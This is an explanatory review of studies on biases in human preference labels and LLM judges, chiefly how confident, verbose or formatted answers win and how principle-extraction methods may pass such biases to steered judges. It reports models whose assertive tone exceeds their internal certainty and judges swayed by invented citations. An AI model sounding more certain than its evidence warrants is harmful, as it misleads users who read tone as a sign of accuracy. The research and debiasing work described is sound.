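Answers with numbered lists won 62% to 73% of the time. This isn't necessarily a bias, since a list may be the best format for instructions or recommendations.

Preferences about neutrality depended on the dataset. Neutral answers won 58.0% of the time on PRISM, which has many value-laden conversations, and 40.8% on Chatbot Arena. Vague answers lost at least about 70% of the time on all three datasets. Findeis and colleagues chose these principles by hand, so the table doesn't show how common biases are among the 400 candidates.

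### Which traits do annotators reward?

The same kind of analysis is now available as a toolkit. In *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), the researchers replaced the principles drafted from the data with a default list of 40 traits, such as "makes more confident statements". Gemini 2.5 Flash marks which answer in a pair shows each trait more. For each trait, the toolkit then calculates a strength, which is ICAI's score of right minus wrong votes divided by the number of pairs. For a trait with accuracy a and coverage c:

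strength = (2a − 1) × c

On Chatbot Arena, for example, the "definitive stance" principle from the ICAI study has a strength of 0.142 × 0.114, or 0.016. The length principle has the same accuracy but a strength of 0.138, because it applies to nearly every pair.

Findeis and colleagues measured the 40 traits on 10,000 Chatbot Arena conversations from mid-2024, on PRISM and on MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with several labels each. These are some of the strengths:

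| The preferred answer… | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| is more factually correct | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| acknowledges own limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| has a more avoidant tone | −0.07 | 0.00 | −0.06 |

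Annotators favoured confident statements on all three datasets, by more than the ICAI principle about definitive stances would suggest. One answer can be somewhat more confident than another without taking a one-sided position, so confidence probably applies to many more pairs than definitive stances do. This may also be why PRISM annotators preferred confident answers overall but showed no preference for definitive stances.

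The table can't show whether the labelers preferred confidence for its own sake, because Gemini tended to mark the same answer as both more confident and more factually correct. Those judgments may often be right, but Gemini could also be mistaking confidence for accuracy, as the crowdworkers in the preamble experiment seem to have done. The researchers warn that Gemini's own biases may exaggerate the link.

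People also disagree about which answer is more confident. Two of the researchers labelled 101 Chatbot Arena comparisons, and when both thought confidence was relevant, they picked the same answer 67% of the time. Gemini matched their combined judgment 84% of the time. GPT-4o-mini, the model used in the ICAI bias study, matched it 70% of the time.

Such mistakes make a real preference look weaker. If a model misidentifies the more confident answer in a random 30% of pairs, a true win rate of 68% for confident answers will look like 57%. The ICAI study may therefore understate the preference, although its principle was worded differently and GPT-4o-mini may have applied it more reliably.

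### Do model judges have the same preferences?

MultiPref allows a direct comparison. Two experts, two non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo, acting as a default judge, labelled each pair. The five traits on which their preferences differed most were:

| The preferred answer… | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| is more verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| has more structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
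| uses more formal language | 0.10 and 0.11 | 0.12 and 0.13 | 0.17 |
| is more concise | −0.26 and −0.27 | −0.31 and −0.32 | −0.32 |
| uses more bold and italics text | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |

Experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo all preferred the same traits, but the experts' preferences were usually the weakest and GPT-4 Turbo's the strongest. Findeis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 Turbo, and to a lesser extent the non-experts, may follow simpler rules that the listed traits capture more easily.

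GPT-4 Turbo's preference for verbose answers was only about 3% stronger than the non-experts', while its preference for formal language was about 36% stronger. If people were just less consistent than the model, random inconsistency should weaken all their preferences by the same proportion. Because the gaps differ, the model seems to give some matters of style more weight than people do.

Confidence isn't one of these five traits, so the groups' preferences for it differed by at most about 0.06. That could still be a large relative difference, because the overall preference for confident answers on MultiPref is only 0.06.

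Using expert annotators instead of non-experts would have reduced the preference for verbosity by about a sixth. GPT-4 Turbo is from 2024, and newer judges may weigh these traits differently.

### What remains when answers are equally long?

Confident answers might win partly because they are longer. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, control for length in their analysis and don't choose the traits in advance. Their method has three steps:

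1. Convert both answers in a pair into embeddings and subtract one from the other. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks such vectors into a few recurring parts, then learns 32 features of the differences. About four of them are active in a typical pair.
2. Have GPT-5 describe each feature in words after reading five pairs in which it is strong. Test the description on 300 other pairs, and discard it if a second model can't use it to predict the feature.
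3. Estimate how much each feature changes an answer's chance of winning when the difference in word count is held constant.

The features explain a fair amount of annotators' choices. A simple model that used only these features achieved 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. In a dataset where some annotators explained their choices, 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones.

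Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Several of the features concern firmness, and annotators' reactions to them depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points | 23% |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points | 12% |
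| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions rather than neutrality | −8 points | 23% |
| PRISM | Won't express personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 points | 20% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |

The two PRISM results are compatible, because annotators could dislike both partisan answers and empty ones. They also favoured answers about abortion that gave substantive information (+11 points) and answers with a neutral, formal tone (+9 points). This fits the ICAI study, in which definitive stances did no better than chance on PRISM.

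Answers with headings, lists or bold text also won 19 percentage points more often on Chatbot Arena when length was held constant. The strongest effect on Chatbot Arena was annotators' dislike of refusals, and Movva and colleagues found that annotators often voted for toxic content as a result. In Anthropic's data, by contrast, annotators preferred a refusal to an answer that engaged with a violent or illegal request. Judges steered toward these two datasets would therefore learn nearly opposite rules about refusals.

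Movva and colleagues held length constant but estimated the effect of each feature separately, so part of a firmness feature's effect could still come from formatting or from how much useful information the answer contains.

### Is a preference for firm answers a mistake?

The labels don't record whether annotators chose a firm answer because it fooled them or because the other one hedged too much. Suppose a user asks how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. One pair of answers is "Three to four days" and "I can't be certain, but it may keep for roughly three to four days, depending on many factors". Another pair is "Ten days" and "Probably three or four days". Choosing the firmer answer is sensible in the first pair and dangerous in the second, but either choice supports the principle "select the more confident response".

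Findeis and colleagues suggest that annotators may have chosen firm answers to counteract models' tendency to qualify everything. The preamble experiment supports this reading, because the cautious instruction produced many refusals and some answers that missed the question. The Chatbot Arena results also support it, because annotators there liked confident answers and disliked avoidant answers and refusals. In Anthropic's data, the feature that lowered the win rate by 14 points combines uncertainty with deflection, so the result doesn't distinguish a dislike of honest doubt from a dislike of evasion.

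Over-hedging by models doesn't explain everything, because readers also preferred unqualified comments in the Reddit data, which people wrote. MultiPref annotators preferred confident statements even though they didn't penalise answers that acknowledged uncertainty or had an avoidant tone. The preference for confidence was small and may partly reflect length, since the annotators strongly preferred verbose answers.

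A preference for firmness does harm when models sound more certain than they have reason to be. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh et al., 2024) found that the assertiveness of models' explanations about the truth of political statements was only weakly related to a separate measure of the models' internal certainty. When internal certainty was low, the explanations sounded much more certain than they should have. An annotator who uses tone to guess which answer is correct therefore learns little from it. The finding also makes penalising hedges less harmful, since a model's hedges may carry little information too.

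Of the studies of human labels described here, only the one by Hosking and colleagues independently checked the facts in the answers. In the ICAI bias study, GPT-4o-mini recorded only which answer fitted each principle. In *Feedback Forensics*, Gemini judged which answer was more correct. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, before their analysis. These three studies can therefore show that annotators often choose confident answers, but not how often those answers were wrong.

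## Does a steered judge take on those biases, and can they be removed?

An annotator's bias could reach a steered judge in three steps. For example, the labels favour confident answers, the extraction algorithm turns that preference into a principle, and the judge follows the principle on pairs where it would otherwise have chosen differently. Researchers have evidence for each step, but nobody has traced one bias through all three.

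The evidence that human labels favour confident answers is strongest on Chatbot Arena, where the answer that took a definitive stance won 57.1% of the pairs to which that principle applied. ICAI can turn such a bias into a principle because it ranks principles by how well they fit the labels, so a bias scores as well as a good reason that fits them equally often. In three of the six runs on ordinary AlpacaEval labels, it selected principles favouring verbose or redundant answers. Findeis and colleagues print three of the six constitutions. None of those three rewards confidence, and one includes an instruction to prefer a "neutral and informative tone".

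A bias toward confidence is less likely than a bias toward length to get through ICAI's selection of principles. Findeis and colleagues list nine principles under assertiveness in their bias study, but on Chatbot Arena only two of them apply to at least 10% of pairs, the threshold ICAI uses. One of the two, avoiding the complexity of an issue, usually pointed to the losing answer, so ICAI would reject it. The other, taking a definitive stance, applies to 11.4% of pairs, and in a training set of 65 pairs it would miss the threshold by chance about 40% of the time. If it did qualify, it would typically score about +1, compared with +9 for the principle about length.

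A broader wording would do better. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis and colleagues) reports a strength of 0.10 for "makes more confident statements" on Chatbot Arena, which would be +6 or +7 on 65 pairs. Whether the bias enters the constitution may therefore depend on how the model happens to phrase it in step 1.

ICAI+ would have a model rewrite the narrow principle, because the principle's accuracy of 57.1% falls in the range for rewriting. The new version might add a sensible exception, such as "unless the question is open". But the algorithm measures success against the labels, so a pair in which annotators chose a confident false answer would support the principle.

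The main evidence for the third step is the experiment with flipped labels, in which five principles made GPT-4o choose answers it would normally reject but barely changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's choices. A capable judge may therefore be more likely than a weak one to take on a bad rule. But several rules on each list in that experiment favoured bad answers, whereas a confidence principle would appear alongside four others that mostly reward good qualities. Nobody has measured how much weight a prompted judge would give it.

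A judge that did follow the principle would also exaggerate the bias, choosing the definitive answer every time when the annotators chose it only 57% of the time. Maximising agreement encourages this, because always choosing the definitive answer matches 57% of the annotators' labels, while choosing it at random on 57% of the pairs would match only 51%.

### How judges respond to confident wording without steering

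Steering could strengthen a judge's preference for confident answers, weaken it or leave it alone, depending on where the judge starts. In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024), researchers paired a correct answer with an incorrect one and added phrases such as "very confidently" or "I'm not sure" without changing the content. They showed each pair in both orders. The table gives the share of pairs on which each default judge chose the correct answer:

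| Judge | Neither answer marked | Correct confident, wrong hedged | Correct hedged, wrong confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0% | 89.4% | 52.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3% | 88.4% | 63.4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5% | 93.5% | 75.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 94.8% | 90.3% |

Every judge did worse when the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one confident, by 25 points for the weakest judge but only 3 for GPT-4o. But adding a confident phrase to the correct answer and leaving the wrong one plain also made all five judges choose the correct answer less often. They favored plain statements most, then emphatic ones, then hedged ones.

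The judges also marked single answers as right or wrong against a reference answer. GPT-4o penalised hedging more in this task than when comparing pairs, accepting 92.7% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain wording and 73.7% in hedged wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo penalised it less, and GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more of GPT-4's correct answers when they were hedged. Nine people did the same task on a sample of 100 questions, three for each kind of wording. Their accuracy was 87.3% for both plain and confident answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. With about 300 human judgments per wording, this test could have missed an effect of a few points, but not one as large as GPT-4o's.

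If annotators really are indifferent to hedging, steering a judge toward their labels won't necessarily make the judge indifferent too. A principle about a trait that annotators neither reward nor punish gets about as many right votes as wrong ones, so ICAI would never select it, and the judge would keep its own dislike of hedges.

Newer judges are harder to fool with tone alone. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, had a model rewrite 500 pairs of answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, so that the wrong answers sounded assertive and the correct ones uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the correct answer 99.0% of the time, and the open models gpt-oss-120b and Gemma 4 26B did so about 92% to 93% of the time. When the wrong answers instead cited invented studies, accuracy fell to 78.8% for Claude, 71.2% for gpt-oss-120b and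 51.0% for Gemma. Fake citations evidently influence these judges much more than assertive wording does.

Yin and colleagues didn't report how the judges performed on the same pairs in their original wording, so some of the errors may have nothing to do with tone. The questions also have known answers, which the models may have seen in training because TruthfulQA dates from 2022. A model that had learned the answers could judge the pairs with little reliance on tone.

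Tone may matter more when a judge can't check an answer against facts. *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025) had models score job-interview answers in confident and hedged versions with equivalent content. The models more often advised against advancing the hedging candidates or advanced them only with reservations.

How a judge works through its criteria also affects its bias toward confident answers. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) made one of two answers sound more confident and measured how much this raised the probability that the judge would choose it. The increase was 4 to 11 points with an ordinary prompt and 8 to 14 points with a prompting method called SCoT. The paper attributes SCoT's increase to criteria such as fluency and authority, which reward an assertive tone. A third method kept the increase to 2 points or less. A learned rubric could therefore make a judge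 more sensitive to tone even if no criterion mentions confidence.

Stronger judges also seem to have less verbosity bias. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) measured this bias by adding harmless padding to answers, and found that it fell from 0.547 for the small Qwen3-1.7B to about 0.13 for MiniMax models. If a stronger judge receives a principle that rewards length, most of its resulting verbosity bias would come from the labels.

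### What a biased principle adds to agreement

Suppose a principle covers a share c of the pairs and is right on a share a of those. Without it, the judge is right on a share b of the same pairs. If the judge then follows the principle whenever it applies, and nothing else changes, its agreement with the labels changes by:

c × (a − b)

For the definitive stance on Chatbot Arena, c is 0.114 and a is 0.571. If the judge had been guessing on those pairs, it gains 0.114 × (0.571 − 0.50), or 0.8 points. If it had been right 65% of the time, it loses 0.9 points. The same calculation for other datasets and for the length principle gives:

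| Principle the judge now follows | Change if it had been guessing | Change if it had been right 65% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Definitive stance, Chatbot Arena | +0.8 points | −0.9 points |
| Definitive stance, AlpacaEval | +0.9 points | −0.7 points |
| Definitive stance, PRISM | −0.3 points | −5.0 points |
| Overly lengthy, Chatbot Arena | +6.9 points | −7.7 points |

A judge can thus acquire the bias for almost no gain in agreement. It may even lose agreement, because ICAI scores a principle against a coin toss, not against the judge that will use it. The prompted judges that Clifford and colleagues tested matched about 60% of Chatbot Arena labels. For a judge at that level, following the definitive-stance principle lowers agreement by 0.3 points, although ICAI would give the principle a positive score.

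The PRISM row shows the risk of reusing a constitution. A developer might extract the principle from Chatbot Arena labels and then apply it to conversations about values, where it covers nearly a third of the pairs but annotators don't share the preference. A judge that had been right on 65% of those pairs would lose 5 points of overall accuracy by following the principle.

Measuring agreement with human labels is a poor way to detect that a judge has taken on a bias on Chatbot Arena. If the judge had been guessing, the principle changes its verdict on half of the pairs it covers, or 5.7% of all pairs. Of every 100 changed verdicts, 57 become right and 43 become wrong, so agreement rises by 0.8 points. That gain would be two standard errors above zero only with about 3,500 labelled pairs.

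### The experiment that would settle it

A direct test would hold correctness fixed and vary only the tone:

1. Choose questions with checkable answers, and write a correct and an incorrect answer to each.
2. Rewrite every answer in a confident and a hedged version, and have people confirm that the claims haven't changed.
3. Make three kinds of pair: two correct answers that differ in tone, two wrong answers that differ in tone, and a hedged correct answer against a confident wrong one.
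4. Have the annotators whose labels produced the constitution compare the answers without a reference.
5. Run the default judge, the steered judge, and the steered judge with any principle about confidence deleted on the same pairs.

Step 2 could use an automatic score to check that the two versions differ in tone. Ghafouri and colleagues built one by training models on 800 texts that 14 people had rated for assertiveness, and its squared error was less than half that of earlier methods.

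Testing on both correct and wrong answers separates a bias toward firmness from a reasonable preference for it, because the hedged version of a wrong answer is less misleading. A judge that picks the firm version equally often whether the answer is correct or wrong is responding to tone. If steering raises that rate toward the annotators' rate, the judge has taken on their bias.

The experiment would need only about 200 matched pairs to distinguish a 57% preference for confident answers from no preference at two standard errors, because every pair tests for that preference.

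*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) already provides a benchmark of 12 biases, including assertiveness. For each bias, the researchers added a misleading cue to 500 human-labelled HelpSteer3 pairs, then used a strong model to discard pairs in which the edit had changed which answer was better. Their score counts only pairs that a judge got right before the edit, so mistakes it was already making don't count as bias. They tested 18 judges, including reward models, and found that the biases varied widely between them.

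None of the studies discussed here tests such pairs on a judge steered with principles, a rubric or examples from human labels. The 2024 study of hedged answers compared people only with default judges, and Yin and colleagues steered their judges with warnings written by the researchers. It is therefore only a plausible inference that a steered judge picks up its annotators' preference for confidence.

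### Editing the constitution or warning the judge

The simplest remedy is to delete the biased principle. Findeis and colleagues recommend that users check a constitution for harmful biases before using it, and they consider this an advantage over reward models, whose biases are hidden in millions of parameters. They also suggest relabelling the data with an edited constitution, but they haven't tested either remedy.

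Deleting a principle removes only the bias it added. The judge still has its own preferences, which in 2024 models included a bias against hedging. Other principles may also reward the same answers, as a rule about "direct" or "practical" answers could favour confident ones without mentioning confidence.

A developer could instead tell the judge to ignore tone. Yin and colleagues compared an ordinary prompt with one that warned of the bias, and with a two-step method in which the judge first criticised its own verdict and then reconsidered it. These are the shares of pairs on which the judges chose the correct answer:

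| Judge | Misleading cue in the wrong answer | Ordinary prompt | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Confident wording | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Confident wording | 92.4% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Confident wording | 92.8% | 96.4% | 96.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Invented citations | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Invented citations | 71.2% | 82.8% | 82.4% |
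| Gemma 4 26B | Invented citations | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |

The warning roughly halved the errors that gpt-oss-120b and Gemma made on confident wording. It also worked better than self-critique on invented citations for all three judges. When Opus 4.6 criticised its own verdicts, it often identified a citation as fake and the claim as false, but still labelled the verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question. Self-critique corrected 28 of Opus 4.6's 106 errors, while the warning corrected 62.

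Warnings can also make judges slightly worse. One about formatting lowered all three judges' accuracy by 0.4 to 0.8 points, and one about position made Opus 4.6 less consistent when the answers swapped places. Self-critique avoided most of these losses but required extra calls to the model. It also works without naming the bias, at least for confident wording. Opus 4.6 scored 99.2% on the confident-wording pairs when Yin and colleagues asked it to look for "any systematic bias".

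Yin and colleagues tried an 8-billion-parameter model that another team had trained to detect four biases other than confidence. With its feedback, gpt-oss-120b and Gemma made slightly more errors on confident wording than with no help.

These results come from factual questions, and Yin and colleagues note that the methods may not work as well on subjective tasks. They also didn't test a prompt that contains a constitution. If a principle rewards definitive answers and the prompt also warns against being swayed by confidence, the judge gets contradictory instructions. Deleting the principle and adding the warning would avoid that.

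### Filtering or rebalancing the pairs

A developer can also remove the bias from the labels before extracting principles. Findeis and colleagues propose dropping some of the pairs that support a biased principle, or adding pairs that contradict it. On Chatbot Arena, the definitive answer won about 333 of the pairs where that principle applied and lost about 250. Dropping about 83 of the wins would make the principle no better than chance, and ICAI would stop selecting it.

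Those 83 pairs are only 1.6% of the dataset. The share of pairs to drop for any trait equals that trait's strength, as *Feedback Forensics* defines it. For the length principle, that share is 13.8%, or about 700 pairs.

Randomly deleting wins of confident answers can also remove those where the confident answer was correct and the other was evasive. It would be better to fact-check the 333 winning answers, which is manageable, and drop only the wins of false ones. Balancing the pairs tagged by GPT-4o-mini would also leave part of the bias in place, because the model often misjudged which answer was more confident.

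Findeis and colleagues point to successful data filtering in other settings, but they haven't tested whether filtering changes a steered judge. The closest evidence comes from Zhou and colleagues, who generated rejected answers that contained a bias cue and trained judges to choose the alternative. They report that this reduced the biases while largely preserving the judges' general accuracy. Their method changes the judge's weights, so it doesn't help a developer who can only prompt a closed model.

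### Collecting better labels

Expert annotators are another option, and extraction makes them more affordable because ICAI can work with 65 pairs. The evidence that they help is mixed. MultiPref's experts liked verbose answers only slightly less than its non-experts did, but the careful checkers in the preamble experiment by Hosking and colleagues caught far more factual errors than the crowdworkers did. The checking itself probably made the difference, so an expert who compares two answers in a minute or two may rely on tone like everyone else.

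Changing the annotation task may therefore matter more than changing the annotators. The annotators whose accuracy barely depended on wording in 2024 had a reference answer. Non-experts can also be given a reference answer or time to look up the claims. This only works for questions with a checkable answer, and it measures correctness, which is one of several things a preference label is supposed to capture.

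Written reasons, like those Bell and colleagues used, also let a developer see whether annotators picked an answer because it sounded sure or because it answered the question. However, an annotator swayed by tone may sincerely write that the answer was "more accurate", so reasons would expose a conscious preference for confident answers more easily than an unconscious one.

### Criteria that don't come from preference labels

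Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, which first appeared in February 2026, avoid deriving the criteria from labels at all. They argue that rubrics learned from preferences can mix real criteria with the quirks of particular annotators or models. In their system, a model judge writes new criteria for each pair of answers:

1. The judge lists the important differences between the two answers.
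2. It turns them into weighted criteria, following a general guideline called a meta-rubric, which says what to prioritise and which failures are unacceptable.
3. It compares the answers on each criterion k and gives a score v_k from −2 to 2, where a positive score favours the first answer.
4. A formula outside the judge combines the scores, using the weights w_k:

s = Σ w_k v_k / Σ w_k

Suppose a judge compares two answers to the question about how long cooked rice keeps in the fridge. The first is "Probably three or four days" and the second is "Ten days". The judge gives accuracy a weight of 5 and directness a weight of 2. If it can check the facts, it might score accuracy +2 and directness −2, so s = (10 − 4)/7 = 0.86 and the hedged answer wins. If it can't, it might score accuracy 0, so s = −4/7 = −0.57 and the confident wrong answer wins on directness. Writing the criteria separately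 lets a reader see this, but tone can still decide the cases where the judge can't check the facts.

The system's second component reduces that risk for some tasks. It checks anything a program can verify, such as a word limit or a known correct answer, and can reject an answer that fails. It can't do this for most open-ended questions.

Human preferences also still influence the process. Jia and colleagues start with a meta-rubric written by experts, then improve it with an automated search. One model proposes additions, deletions and changes, and another judges about 2,000 human-labelled pairs with each new version. The search keeps the versions that match the most labels. The model that proposes the changes receives only the overall accuracy, not the pairs, so it can't copy a quirk from a single example.

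But the search still selects edits for how well they fit the labels. If an edit that favours definitive answers gained the 0.8 points calculated above, it would match 16 more of the 2,000 labels, and it could survive if competing edits gained less. Developers then revise the guideline for particular subjects after studying where it disagrees with preference data, which can also introduce annotators' habits. Jia and colleagues report leading results on four benchmarks for reward models, but overall accuracy doesn't show whether confident wording influenced the verdicts.

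### The price of removing a bias

If annotators really prefer confident answers, a judge that ignores confidence will match fewer of their labels. On Chatbot Arena, ignoring the definitive stance lowers agreement by at most about 0.8 points if the judge can then only guess on the affected pairs. That is about a twentieth of the 15-point gap between the default judge and the human ceiling. A judge that scores above 57% on those pairs without using confidence loses nothing and may gain.

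Removing the length bias could reduce agreement more. A judge that stopped following the length principle on Chatbot Arena could lose up to 6.9 points, nearly half of the same gap. The real loss would be smaller, because longer answers often win for reasons a judge can recognise without relying on length. Still, a developer who reports only agreement would conclude that the debiased judge is worse.

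The human ceiling has the same flaw. When two annotators both believe a confident false answer, they agree, which raises the ceiling. Part of the gap between a judge and the ceiling may therefore come from shared mistakes that the judge shouldn't learn.

Whether to accept the loss in agreement depends on what the labels are for. Someone who wants to predict which answers a group of users will choose should keep the preference for confident answers, since it is part of what they are predicting. Someone who wants a judge for medical or legal answers probably collected the labels as a substitute for checking quality, so their judge should not reward a confident error because annotators liked it. That developer needs to measure both agreement on ordinary pairs and accuracy on pairs where a hedged answer is correct and a confident one is wrong. They should expect some remedies to lower agreement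 while raising accuracy.
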